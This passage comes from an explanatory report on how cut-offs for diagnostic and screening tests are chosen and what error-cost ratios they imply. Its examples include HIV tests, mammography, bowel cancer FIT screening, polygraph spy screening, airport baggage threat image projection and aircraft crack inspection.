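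The same cut-off would imply different error costs elsewhere. If only 5% of a hospital's nodules were malignant and the error rates stayed the same, a cut-off of 10 would give the lowest expected cost for cost ratios between about 12 and 38. The choice of 10 is also statistically uncertain. By Metz's formula, a sensitivity of 75% measured from 20 cancers has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients.

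Van Calster and colleagues found another problem with using Youden's index to judge a model at a fixed action probability. The ovarian model underestimated risk in their sample, which had 23% more cancers than predicted. They corrected its estimates and kept the action probability at 10%. More women then had an estimated risk above 10%, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Youden's index got worse even though the probabilities were more accurate. They recommend net benefit instead.

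### The point closest to the top-left corner

Another common rule selects the point on the ROC curve closest to the top-left corner, where a perfect test would be. It minimises the distance

√((1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)²).

*Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a 2008 comparison of methods for mental health questionnaires, describes choosing the point closest to the top-left corner of the ROC plot as giving equal weight to sensitivity and specificity. Youden's index also weights them equally, but the two rules can select different cut-offs. *UCtracker*, a 2026 paper on a DNA test for urothelial cancer, wrongly treats the point with the highest index as the point closest to the corner.

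Maximising sensitivity plus specificity and minimising the distance to the top-left corner of the ROC plot select different cut-offs for Metz's simulated reader. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 0.63 if the two highest ratings count as positive and 0.60 if the three highest do, so the first rule selects two. The distance to the corner is 0.32 for two ratings and 0.28 for three, so the second rule selects three. At a prevalence of 5%, counting three ratings minimises expected cost only if a missed case costs between about 25 and 51 times as much as a false positive.

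Nobody has to pay for distance on a graph, and squaring the error rates has no obvious meaning in terms of harm. One can still work out which costs would justify the rule's choice. On a smooth curve, the distance is smallest where the slope equals the false-positive rate divided by the miss rate. The error-cost ratio that would make this the best point is

[(1 − p)/p] × (miss rate/false-positive rate).

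The ratio implied by Youden's index depends only on prevalence, but the ratio implied by the corner rule also depends on the test's error rates. The corner rule can therefore imply different costs for the same harm when two tests are used for the same disease in the same population. The two rules agree if the miss rate and the false-positive rate are equal at the chosen point, as in the worked example with equal spreads.

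Smits reports that the odds ratio was even more popular than Youden's index for choosing cut-offs in 2010. The odds ratio is the number of true positives times the number of true negatives, divided by the number of false positives times the number of false negatives. In the thyroid study, it is infinite at a cut-off of 4 because there are no false negatives, so maximising it would select that cut-off regardless of error costs.

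Some researchers have tried to fix Youden's index instead of replacing it. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*, a 2026 review, lists versions that weight sensitivity and specificity unequally and others that account for prevalence. A version with both the correct prevalence and the correct costs is the same as the expected-cost rule, so it needs the same information.

### When the index is reasonable

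Smits objects to using the index by default, but he thinks its implied weights can suit a health system. Where a disease is rare, the system typically runs a screening test, and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. False alarms are then fairly harmless, so a high weight on misses makes sense. Where most of the people tested have the disease, a positive result may lead directly to an invasive procedure, so a higher weight on false alarms makes sense.

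This is a good argument about the direction in which the costs often change, but it does not establish their size. When a disease becomes about ten times rarer, missing it does not necessarily become ten times worse relative to a false alarm. The health system would still have to check that 99 is a reasonable ratio at a prevalence of 1%. Smits says that a decision maker needs only a qualitative judgement about which error is more important to avoid. That is not enough for the thyroid score, because knowing only that a miss is worse than a false alarm rules out just one of the six cut-offs in the table, the cut-off of 6.

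Researchers in the early stages of developing a test may know neither the prevalence nor the consequences of errors. Smits says they don't need a cut-off yet. They can use the area under the ROC curve to find out whether the test separates the two groups, and leave the cut-off until someone has to act on the results. An AI developer about to release a model does have to act, but Youden's index cannot supply the trigger if the developer has no labelled positives, because the index includes sensitivity, which is measured on those positives.

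The index also remains useful for Youden's original purpose of rating tests. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, use it to check whether a test is better than chance and whether a new test improves on an old one. In bladder cancer data, for example, the index was 0.62 for the immunoCyt test and 0.43 for a pathologist's examination of cells. They regard which error matters more as a clinical decision, not a statistical one.

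Even as a rating of a test, the index can mislead when a disease is rare. *Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (2017) multiplies it by 2p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, to obtain the average amount by which a test result changes a person's estimated risk. For a test with an index of 0.60, the average change is 30 percentage points at a prevalence of 50%, but only 1.2 percentage points at 1%.

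## How do medical screening programmes choose their cut-offs in practice?

Screening programmes need a cut-off even if nobody has estimated how much harm a missed case does. Manufacturers chose the cut-offs for the early HIV tests. In mammography, radiologists in effect set their own as they read the images. In bowel cancer screening, national health services choose the cut-off, often starting from the number of follow-up examinations their hospitals can carry out.

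### HIV blood tests

Early HIV screening tests checked blood for antibodies to the virus and gave a continuous reading. Swets and colleagues report that each manufacturer set the cut-off for its own test and the US regulator approved it. They found no published reason for any of the cut-offs, but some signs that the manufacturers had aimed for the largest share of right answers. One company turned down an offer of software that doctors could have used to work out a cut-off for their own setting.

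Cut-offs differed widely between tests. In a 1987 evaluation, one test flagged 95% of infected cases and 17% of uninfected cases, and a second flagged 92% and 5%. Both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, so they separated the two groups about equally well and differed mainly in how lenient their cut-offs were. Swets and colleagues found it hard to imagine a good reason for approving both for the same settings.

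The manufacturers had set these cut-offs for screening donated blood. In that setting, a false alarm wastes one pint of clean blood, while a miss can infect the patient who receives the donation, so the cut-off should be lenient for a given prevalence. Doctors later used the same tests, with the same cut-offs, to diagnose people. Swets and colleagues note that sending an alarmed, uninfected person for more tests is a more serious mistake than discarding a clean pint. For someone taking a test for life or health insurance, a false positive could have lifelong consequences. Because false alarms do more harm in diagnosis, they call for a stricter cut-off there.

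Prevalence also changed, and by much more. The table compares four groups that took the tests. The first two tests have the same area under the curve, so replacing the second with the first is roughly like lowering a cut-off. It raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 12. The last three columns are calculated from those figures for 100,000 people or donations.

| Group | Infected per 100,000 | Extra infections found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra infection |
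|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk blood donors | 30 | 0.9 | 11,996 | 13,300 |
| High-risk blood donors | 95 | 2.9 | 11,989 | 4,200 |
| Military recruits | 150 | 4.5 | 11,982 | 2,700 |
| Visitors to methadone clinics | 45,000 | 1,350 | 6,600 | 5 |

For low-risk donors, the lenient test is better only if missing an infected donation is more than 13,300 times as bad as discarding a clean one, which a blood bank might conceivably accept. At a clinic that treats heroin addiction with methadone, missing an infection need only be more than five times as bad as a false alarm, which most clinics would accept.

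One cut-off can be right for two groups only if the error-cost ratio and the odds against infection change by the same factor. That could happen by chance for blood donors and clinic visitors, because donors are rarely infected and clean blood is cheap to replace. It is much less likely for military recruits, who are infected nearly as rarely as donors but are harmed by a false alarm as much as anyone else. The lenient cut-off is hard to defend for recruits because it produces 2,700 extra false alarms for each extra infection it detects.

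Swets and colleagues calculated that, with constant costs, the best slope would range from about 3,000 for low-risk donors to about 1 at the methadone clinics. The corresponding false-positive rates and sensitivities would differ by about 50 percentage points. The figures in the table are rough because the error rates come from a single sample of cases, but the 1,500-fold range in prevalence does not depend on that sample.

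Laboratories ran a more accurate confirmatory test after a positive HIV screening result. Even so, among company employees, about 0.3% of whom were infected, a person who tested positive on both had only a 13% probability of having HIV. By 2000, better confirmatory tests had made false diagnoses rare, and new drugs had made finding an infection far more valuable. Swets and colleagues thought the important decision had by then become whom to test, and they argued for screening almost every adult.

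### Mammography

A radiologist reading a mammogram by eye has a personal cut-off, the degree of suspicion at which she asks for more images or a biopsy. Nobody writes it down, so researchers have to infer it from her results. Swets and colleagues used four clinical studies from the 1980s to estimate a typical operating point for telling malignant abnormalities from benign ones, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%.

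The slope formula turns this point into an error-cost ratio under two assumptions. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the ROC curve has a slope of about 1.3 at this point. If 32% of the women have cancer, as in the referral hospital that Swets and colleagues use for their calculations, the odds against cancer are 2.1 to 1. Dividing the odds by the slope gives a ratio of 1.6. Hardly anyone would say that a missed breast cancer is only 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Either the radiologists used a stricter cut-off than their own values would justify, or they were used to seeing patients with a lower prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, the same operating point would imply a ratio of about 15.

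Needle biopsies, which are less invasive than surgical ones, also made false positives in mammography less harmful. Under decision theory, radiologists should then use a more lenient cut-off. Swets and colleagues suspected that radiologists had done so, but they had no data to check this.

With a computer aid, someone has to make the choice openly. In one of their studies, general radiologists rated each mammogram on a checklist of visual features, and a statistical rule turned the ratings into a probability of cancer. When the radiologists could see this probability, the area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. A hospital could use this improvement to raise sensitivity from 67% to 80% while keeping the false-positive rate at 20%, or to cut the false-positive rate from 20% to 8% while keeping sensitivity at 67%. For 1,000 patients at the referral hospital, the choice is between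 finding 42 more cancers and raising 82 fewer false alarms. Finding more cancers is better if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

The same improvement would look very different in a screening programme. If 5 of every 1,000 women had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, then for every 1,000 women the hospital could either find 0.65 more cancers or raise 119 fewer false alarms. The error rates would probably change, however, because the study used only mammograms with a visible abnormality. Under these assumptions, finding more cancers would be better only if a miss were more than 184 times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever sets the cut-off of an AI system that reads mammograms has to make this choice too, so one hospital could report more cancers found while another, using the same software, reports fewer women called back for a second examination.

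If the software reports a probability of cancer, its cut-off is an action probability and gives the cost ratio directly. For example, a cut-off of 5% implies a ratio of 19, and a cut-off of 2% implies a ratio of 49.

### Bowel cancer and the supply of colonoscopies

Bowel cancers and large polyps often bleed, so the faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures haemoglobin, the red protein in blood, in a stool sample that people collect at home. If the result is above the cut-off, which is set in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, the programme invites the person for a colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and can remove polyps before they become cancerous.

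*Interval cancers in a national colorectal screening programme* (Clark, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most common cut-off in the world is 20. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands use higher ones because their capacity for colonoscopies is limited. When Clark and colleagues wrote, the cut-off was 80 in Scotland, 120 in England, and 150 in Wales and Northern Ireland. People with the same amount of blood in their stool could therefore get a colonoscopy in one part of the country and an all-clear in another. Wales has since moved to 80 and Northern Ireland to 120, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026).

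England also uses a much lower cut-off for people who already have symptoms. Official guidance recommends urgent investigation for them at a result of 10 (Whyte and Sun, 2025, *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*). The slope formula also implies a lower cut-off for this group, because cancer is more common among people with symptoms.

| Programme | Cut-off | Participants flagged | Estimated sensitivity for cancer |
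|---|---|---|---|
| England | 120 | 1.8% (2023) | 48% (2014 pilot) |
| Scotland | 80 | 3.1% (2017–18) | 59% (2017–18) |
| Netherlands | Above 20 | 4.5% (2024) | 73% (2021) |

The Dutch figures come from *Monitor Dutch colorectal cancer screening programme 2024* (2025) by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. The report also gives a specificity of 95.6%. The English sensitivity comes from *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening*, which analysed a pilot with 27,238 participants and estimated that a cut-off of 20 would raise sensitivity to 82% and flag 7.8% of participants. In Australia, 5.8% of tests were positive in 2024. Rates from 2018 and 2019 in AIHW's *Latest NBCSP performance indicator results* suggest a sensitivity of about 76%.

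People without symptoms who test negative do not have a colonoscopy, so the Scottish and Dutch programmes estimate sensitivity from *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a negative test and before the next one is due. In the first year of Scotland's FIT programme, screening found 801 cancers and there were 548 interval cancers, which gives a sensitivity of 59% (801 of 1,349). A later study of one Scottish region, *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers*, found a lower sensitivity of 53% at the same cut-off. Of the 546 cancers diagnosed within two years of a test between 2017 and 2021, 289 had followed a positive result.

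Scotland's cut-off has a history similar to that of the HIV tests. A 2010 pilot used a cut-off of 80 with one manufacturer's test. The national programme later bought another manufacturer's test and kept the same cut-off, although Clark and colleagues point out that different FIT systems give different readings.

England is the clearest case of a cut-off set by capacity. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, recommended a more sensitive test in 2018. Whyte and Sun report that the recommended cut-off was 20 and that ministers agreed to it. The health service then wanted to know how far it could lower the cut-off in practice, and the government commissioned Whyte and Sun to predict the consequences. They estimated that, for the population of 2025, about 79,000 people a year would attend a follow-up examination at a cut-off of 120, 107,000 at 80 and 301,000 at 20.

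In January 2026 England began lowering its cut-off for bowel cancer screening from 120 to 80. The National Screening Committee expects the change to take until March 2028, to give screening centres time to recruit staff. NHS England (2026) expects to offer 35% more screening colonoscopies a year. Whyte and Sun predict that the move to 80 will prevent 867 deaths from bowel cancer a year once people have had 25 years of screening at the new cut-off. A move to 20 would prevent 3,706. The move to 80 therefore gives about 23% of the benefit of a move to 20, for about 13% of the extra follow-up examinations. These long-term predictions are very uncertain, but they suggest that the move to 80 will prevent more deaths per extra examination than a further move from 80 to 20 would, although the further move would prevent more deaths in total.

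A screening programme could find more cancers without lowering its cut-off if more people with a positive result attended the follow-up examination. About 77% attend in England, compared with 85% in the Netherlands. If England matched the Dutch rate at a cut-off of 120, it would find roughly 670 more cancers a year with about 8,300 more attendances, assuming that people who now stay away have cancer as often as those who attend. Lowering the cut-off to 80 would find 663 more with about 28,300 more attendances.

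When the number of colonoscopies is fixed, the best cut-off depends on which ages a programme screens and how often, as well as on error costs and prevalence. For example, a programme can use a strict cut-off and test people frequently, or a lenient one and test them less often. In *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening* (2022), Whyte and three colleagues took the number of colonoscopies as given and asked which ages to screen and how often.

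### Different cut-offs for men and women

Women tend to have less haemoglobin in their stool than men. At Scotland's cut-off of 80, the test flags 63% of the cancers in men and 55% of those in women. Clark and colleagues calculate that the programme could equalise these rates by lowering the cut-off for women to about 40, which would require about 4,050 more colonoscopies a year, an increase of 67% for women. A Stockholm programme that used cut-offs of 40 for women and 80 for men overcorrected, with interval cancers making up 25% of the total in women and 38% in men.

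Cut-offs that minimise expected cost can give men and women different sensitivities. If a missed cancer is as bad for men as for women, and so is an unnecessary colonoscopy, the programme should set the two cut-offs so that finding one more cancer would mean the same number of extra unnecessary colonoscopies in each group. A Danish study that Clark and colleagues cite found that separate cut-offs by age and sex could detect more cancers with fewer colonoscopies, but would increase the inequality in sensitivity. A programme with a limited supply of colonoscopies may have to choose between finding as many cancers as possible and missing the same share of cancers in each group.

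### Working back from a cut-off to a cost ratio

None of these cut-offs has a stated error-cost ratio. The National Screening Committee comes closest to stating one, because it compares policies by quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) and by *net monetary benefit*, the money value of the health gained minus the cost of the policy. These measures put a value on both kinds of error, but the cut-off the committee recommended is not the one in use.

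In bowel cancer screening, countries such as England set a fixed workload, which for a rare disease amounts to capping the false-positive rate. At Scotland's cut-off, for example, the programme flags 3.1% of participants, and the false-positive rate is 3.0%.

A wide range of cost ratios can justify a single operating point. In the Netherlands in 2021, for every person found to have cancer at a colonoscopy after a positive test, about 21 were found not to have it. Following up positive results is therefore worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than 21 times as bad as an unnecessary colonoscopy. Among people with a negative result, about 1,400 did not develop an interval cancer for every one who did, so leaving them alone is right if the ratio is below 1,400. Any ratio between 21 and 1,400 would therefore justify using the test at that cut-off rather than examining everyone or no one.

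Results at neighbouring cut-offs narrow the range. Clark and colleagues recorded each participant's haemoglobin level, so they could calculate what would have happened at other cut-offs. They assumed that the number of cancers would stay the same and that every cancer below the cut-off would become an interval cancer. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with flagging no one.

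| Cut-off | Participants flagged | Cancers flagged | Extra false alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.7% | 43.7% | 16 |
| 120 | 2.3% | 52.4% | 29 |
| 80 | 3.1% | 59.4% | 49 |
| 40 | 5.1% | 68.2% | 98 |
| 20 | 8.1% | 75.8% | 171 |
| 10 | 12.2% | 80.3% | 396 |

The programme's 569,382 negative results were 96.9% of the total, so it tested about 588,000 people. The 1,349 cancers among them give a prevalence of 0.23%, or 230 per 100,000. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 40 flags another 2,000 people per 100,000 tested. About 20 of them have cancer, which is another 8.8% of the 230 cases. The other 1,980 do not, so the lower cut-off produces about 98 extra false positives for each extra cancer it detects (1,980 divided by the unrounded 20.2).

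If Scotland chose a cut-off of 80 over both 120 and 40 by weighing the errors, it must regard a missed cancer as between 49 and 98 times as bad as an unnecessary colonoscopy. On the same curve, a cut-off of 120 would imply a ratio between 29 and 49, and a cut-off of 20 a ratio between 171 and 396. These are England's old cut-off and the one its advisers recommended, so the two imply very different judgements of how bad a missed cancer is, although England uses a different FIT system and its exact figures would differ.

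The calculation behind this range counts interval cancers as the cancers that the test missed. Some interval cancers were still harmless polyps at the time of the test, which makes the estimated sensitivity too low, and some missed cancers cause no symptoms within two years, which makes it too high. The calculation also assumes that everyone with a positive result has a colonoscopy.

A more important assumption is that only cancers count as cases. Bowel screening also aims to prevent cancer by removing polyps, and many people without cancer have polyps worth removing. In the Netherlands in 2024, about 24 people who had a colonoscopy after a positive test did not have cancer for every one who did. If advanced polyps also count as cases, there were only about two non-cases for every case. Counting polyps would therefore lower Scotland's implied ratio, perhaps by a lot.

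The calculation also treats the cut-off as a free choice, but a shortage of colonoscopies limits that choice. If a health service would like a cut-off of 20 but can only staff a cut-off of 80, the implied ratio of 49 to 98 reflects its staffing as well as its view of cancer. The ratio can still be interpreted as a trade-off. When colonoscopies are scarce, each one given to a healthy person is unavailable to someone else, who may have symptoms and be more likely to have cancer. The harm of a false alarm includes that loss, which shrinks as the service trains more staff. Whyte and Sun therefore recommend comparing screening with other uses by the net monetary benefit of each additional colonoscopy.

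The physical harm of a colonoscopy seems too small to explain the ratio. The Dutch programme recorded complications in 194 of 59,576 colonoscopies in 2024 (0.33%), and two people died. At that death rate, 98 unnecessary colonoscopies for each extra cancer found would mean roughly one death for every 300 extra cancers found.

The same back-calculation gives a strange result with Whyte and Sun's predictions for England. Lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 adds about 42 follow-up attendances by people without cancer for each extra cancer found. Lowering it from 80 to 40 adds only 18 per extra cancer, and lowering it from 40 to 20 adds 92. The number should rise steadily as the cut-off falls, because people with less blood in their stool are less likely to have cancer. If the predictions were exactly right, no cost ratio would justify stopping at 80, because anyone willing to accept 42 attendances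 per extra cancer would also accept 18.

The likely explanation is a shortage of labelled positives. The predictions for lower cut-offs rest on 73 cancers from the English pilot, of which 65 were above a cut-off of 40 and 44 above a cut-off of 60. Whyte and Sun had to interpolate the figures for 80 and 120, which they put at 42 and 38. The official estimate that the new cut-off will find 663 more cancers a year is thus extrapolated from the difference of four cancers between those two figures. The routine programme had far larger numbers, but they could not supply the missing figures because England offered colonoscopies only to people above 120 and so had no record of how many cancers colonoscopy would have found below that level.

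## How does security screening choose when real targets are extremely rare?

About one in 440 participants in Scotland's bowel screening programme had cancer, and many of the cancers the test missed came to light within two years. Spies, bombs in luggage and cracks in aircraft wings can be much rarer, and a missed one may go unnoticed until it does damage. Nearly all alarms in security screening are therefore false, and the people who run it seldom have enough confirmed positives to measure how many real threats they catch.

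### What very low prevalence does to a test

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, there are 999 people without the condition for every person with it. For even half of the alarms to be right, the test would have to be 999 times as likely to flag someone with the condition as someone without it. With a sensitivity of 80%, that means a false-positive rate of 0.08%. A stricter cut-off lowers the false-positive rate but misses more real cases.

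Screening can be worthwhile even when the large majority of alarms are false, because a miss can be bad enough to justify hundreds of false alarms. But the high share of false alarms limits what anyone should conclude from a single alarm.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 5%, an analyst needs at least 59 labelled positives, as explained earlier. To expect that many, an agency would have to test about 59,000 people at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, or 5.9 million at 1 in 100,000. It would then have to identify all 59, including those who passed. The false-positive rate is much easier to estimate because almost everyone tested is a negative, so the rate is close to the share of all people flagged.

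### Looking for spies with the polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signals while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the answers are truthful. Several US agencies use it to screen their staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this practice and worked through a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which it considered better than any real polygraph screening would achieve. The last three rows of the table are calculated from its figures.

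| | Sensitive cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| False alarms per spy caught | 200 | 20 |
| Probability that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Probability that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The strict cut-off classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but lets eight of the ten spies through. Passing it lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%.

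Moving from the strict to the sensitive cut-off catches six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or 260 for each extra spy. The sensitive cut-off is therefore better than the strict one if missing a spy is more than 260 times as bad as flagging a loyal employee. If it is less than about 20 times as bad, the agency should drop the test and investigate nobody. If it is more than about 4,200 times as bad, the agency should skip the test and investigate all 10,000 people. These limits depend on the optimistic assumption that an investigation always recognises a spy.

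The report concluded that polygraph testing offers "an unacceptable choice" between too many loyal employees falsely judged deceptive and too many serious threats left undetected, and that it is not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. The hypothetical alone does not prove this conclusion, because the test looks well worth having if missing a spy is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio many people would accept. At that ratio, the errors at the sensitive cut-off are together as bad as 3,598 false alarms, compared with 10,000 if the agency tests nobody.

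The case against the polygraph depends more on how much worse real conditions are than the hypothetical. One difference is prevalence, which the National Research Council found to matter far more than the accuracy of the test or the cut-off. The council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the history of the FBI. If that were the true prevalence, the sensitive cut-off would flag about 20,000 loyal employees for each spy caught. If missing a spy is 1,000 times as harmful as flagging a loyal employee, using the test would then do about 16 times as much harm as not using it. The true prevalence is unknown because nobody can count the spies the FBI never caught.

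Accuracy is also likely to be lower than assumed. With an area under the curve of 0.70 instead of 0.90, catching 80% of spies at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 produces 634 false alarms for each spy caught, according to tables the National Research Council published with the report. The committee could not base its accuracy estimate on real spies. All 57 studies it used concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four imitated screening by asking general questions afterwards. Someone who lies about a mock theft has little at stake and a precise event in mind. The committee feared that accuracy would be lower still with real spies, who have a strong motive to learn countermeasures, such as deliberately altering the bodily signals the machine records.

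Agencies seemed to have chosen strict cut-offs. The Department of Defense reported significant responses or substantive information from 290 of 8,784 examinations, about 3%. Since nearly all of these must be false alarms, the false-positive rate is also roughly 3%, and the committee could use it to find the sensitivity for any assumed ROC curve. Sensitivity was 48% for an area under the curve of 0.90, 25% for 0.80 and 14% for 0.70. At the FBI, fewer than 1% of about 700 tests had results that remained unresolved. A flag rate of 1% implies a sensitivity of 30% at best, and 7% for an area of 0.70.

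A strict cut-off can still be useful if the prospect of a test deters spies or prompts people to admit wrongdoing. The committee thought both effects likely but found little scientific evidence about deterrence. The ROC curve does not measure these benefits, because they depend on what employees believe about the test. Officials may also put too much faith in the test. Committee members met counterintelligence officials who regarded anyone who passed as "cleared", and warned that such confidence could lead agencies to relax other precautions. Robert Hanssen spied within the FBI for 15 years, and the committee judged that three tests of the kind then in use would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

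### Artificial threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which bags need a further search. Because real threats are extremely rare, airports use *threat image projection* to add artificial ones. The software selects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb, places it inside the image of a real passenger's bag and adjusts it to match. The screener responds as usual, and the system records a hit or a miss and gives feedback.

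Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe three purposes of threat image projection: to make threats less rare for the screener, to give feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and to measure performance. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

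The gain in data is large. At the European airport in the study, the average hit rate was 88%, and each stored threat in the analysis appeared an average of about 376 times in a year. With that many appearances, a hit rate of 88% has a standard deviation of under 2 percentage points. By comparison, the National Research Council could cite only 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994.

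A precise hit rate on artificial threats is a good estimate of sensitivity only if screeners treat them like real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats, and the ratings suggest that 34% of such images contain a visible artefact or an implausible scene. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. However, a screener who learns to spot artefacts will have a higher hit rate without being better at finding real threats.

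Results from another kind of test are much worse. In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, 95% of dangerous items got past airport security, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. This figure and the 88% hit rate come from different countries and methods, so the difference between them does not measure the error in either, but it is a reason not to assume that the 88% applies to every threat.

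A minimum hit rate also limits misses but not false positives. A screener in danger of falling below it can raise their hit rate by looking more carefully or by sending more bags for a search. To tell which, the airport would also need the screener's false-positive rate, which it can measure on bags without a projected threat.

### Why people miss rare targets

One reason for projecting threats is that people change their cut-off when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool among other objects in images made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also decided faster that an image had no tool when tools were rarer. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated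 the experiment with realistic X-ray images of bags, and the miss rate rose from 20% at 50% prevalence to 46% at 2% prevalence.

The findings mostly suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they demand more evidence before saying yes, which puts them at a different point on the same ROC curve. If they were seeing less well, the curve itself would be worse. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. At low prevalence, observers moved their cut-off towards "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The average change in d′, which measures how well they separated targets from other images, was 0.13 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero. The size of the cut-off shift is less certain than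 its existence, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons.

Evidence from searches where targets are common supports the same conclusion. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reports a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Observers raised more false alarms instead of missing more targets. They did not answer "yes" any faster, although "yes" was nearly always right, so haste alone is a poor explanation of the effect.

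A shift of cut-off may not fully explain why screeners miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, so they sometimes decide on less evidence. In some experiments d′ also falls at low prevalence, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found that drop extremely small compared with the shift of cut-off. Some misses are also slips of the hand, which observers in one laboratory experiment caught when they could correct their last answer.

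### Is the shift a mistake?

The slope formula recommends a stricter cut-off when a condition becomes rarer, so observers who miss more rare targets may be doing what decision theory advises. In the earlier worked example, where the two groups' scores are two standard deviations apart, someone who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should miss 16% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 90% at a prevalence of 1%. The miss rate in the 2005 experiment rose much less, from 7% to 30%.

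The shift is a mistake only if misses are much worse than false alarms, as they are at an airport. Suppose one bag in a million contains a bomb, and missing it is a million times as bad as searching a harmless bag. The best slope on the ROC curve is then about 1, the same as if half the bags contained bombs and both errors were equally bad. The screener should therefore be as ready to flag a bag as a volunteer who finds a tool in every second image. Experience on the job would make the screener less ready to flag bags, because screeners see every day how rare bombs are, but not how much harm a missed one does.

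Professional screeners show the effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested recently trained US officers on five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the officers found threats more reliably in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Across the studies they combined, Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift.

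Their analysis does suggest that the problem appears larger in the laboratory than it is in real screening. The shift was larger when observers learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, observers who get this feedback are repeatedly told that "no target" was correct. Most real screeners don't get feedback after every image.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short periods of frequent targets and feedback. It also raised false alarms, as expected if it moved the cut-off back without improving observers' ability to distinguish targets. Threat image projection resembles this remedy, so part of any gain in hit rate probably comes with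 more bag searches. In breast screening, inserted test images did no better than a second reader at raising sensitivity, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Frequent artificial threats may also fail to prepare screeners for an unusual one. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players were thus much worse at finding individually rare items, even though illegal items as a group were not rare. If screeners behave the same way, they could have a high hit rate on projected threats that are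 mostly guns and knives, yet miss an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

### Cracks in aircraft wings

An airport at least has a record of how its screeners perform. In the 1970s the US Air Force tested its inspectors of metal parts by taking 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, which are electric currents that a crack disturbs. Swets and colleagues plotted each technician's sensitivity against their false-positive rate. The points covered almost the whole usable area of the ROC plot, and the false-positive rates ran from zero to nearly 100%.

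Each technician had in effect chosen his own cut-off, and nobody controlled the choice. Some would have sent nearly every sound wing for repair. Accuracy also differed between bases, though technicians at the same base were much alike. The average area under the curve ranged from about 0.95 at the best base to 0.55, barely better than chance, at the worst. The technicians answered only yes or no, so each supplied a single point instead of a curve. Agreeing on a cut-off would have made the technicians more consistent, but those at the worst bases also needed to learn how to read the images.

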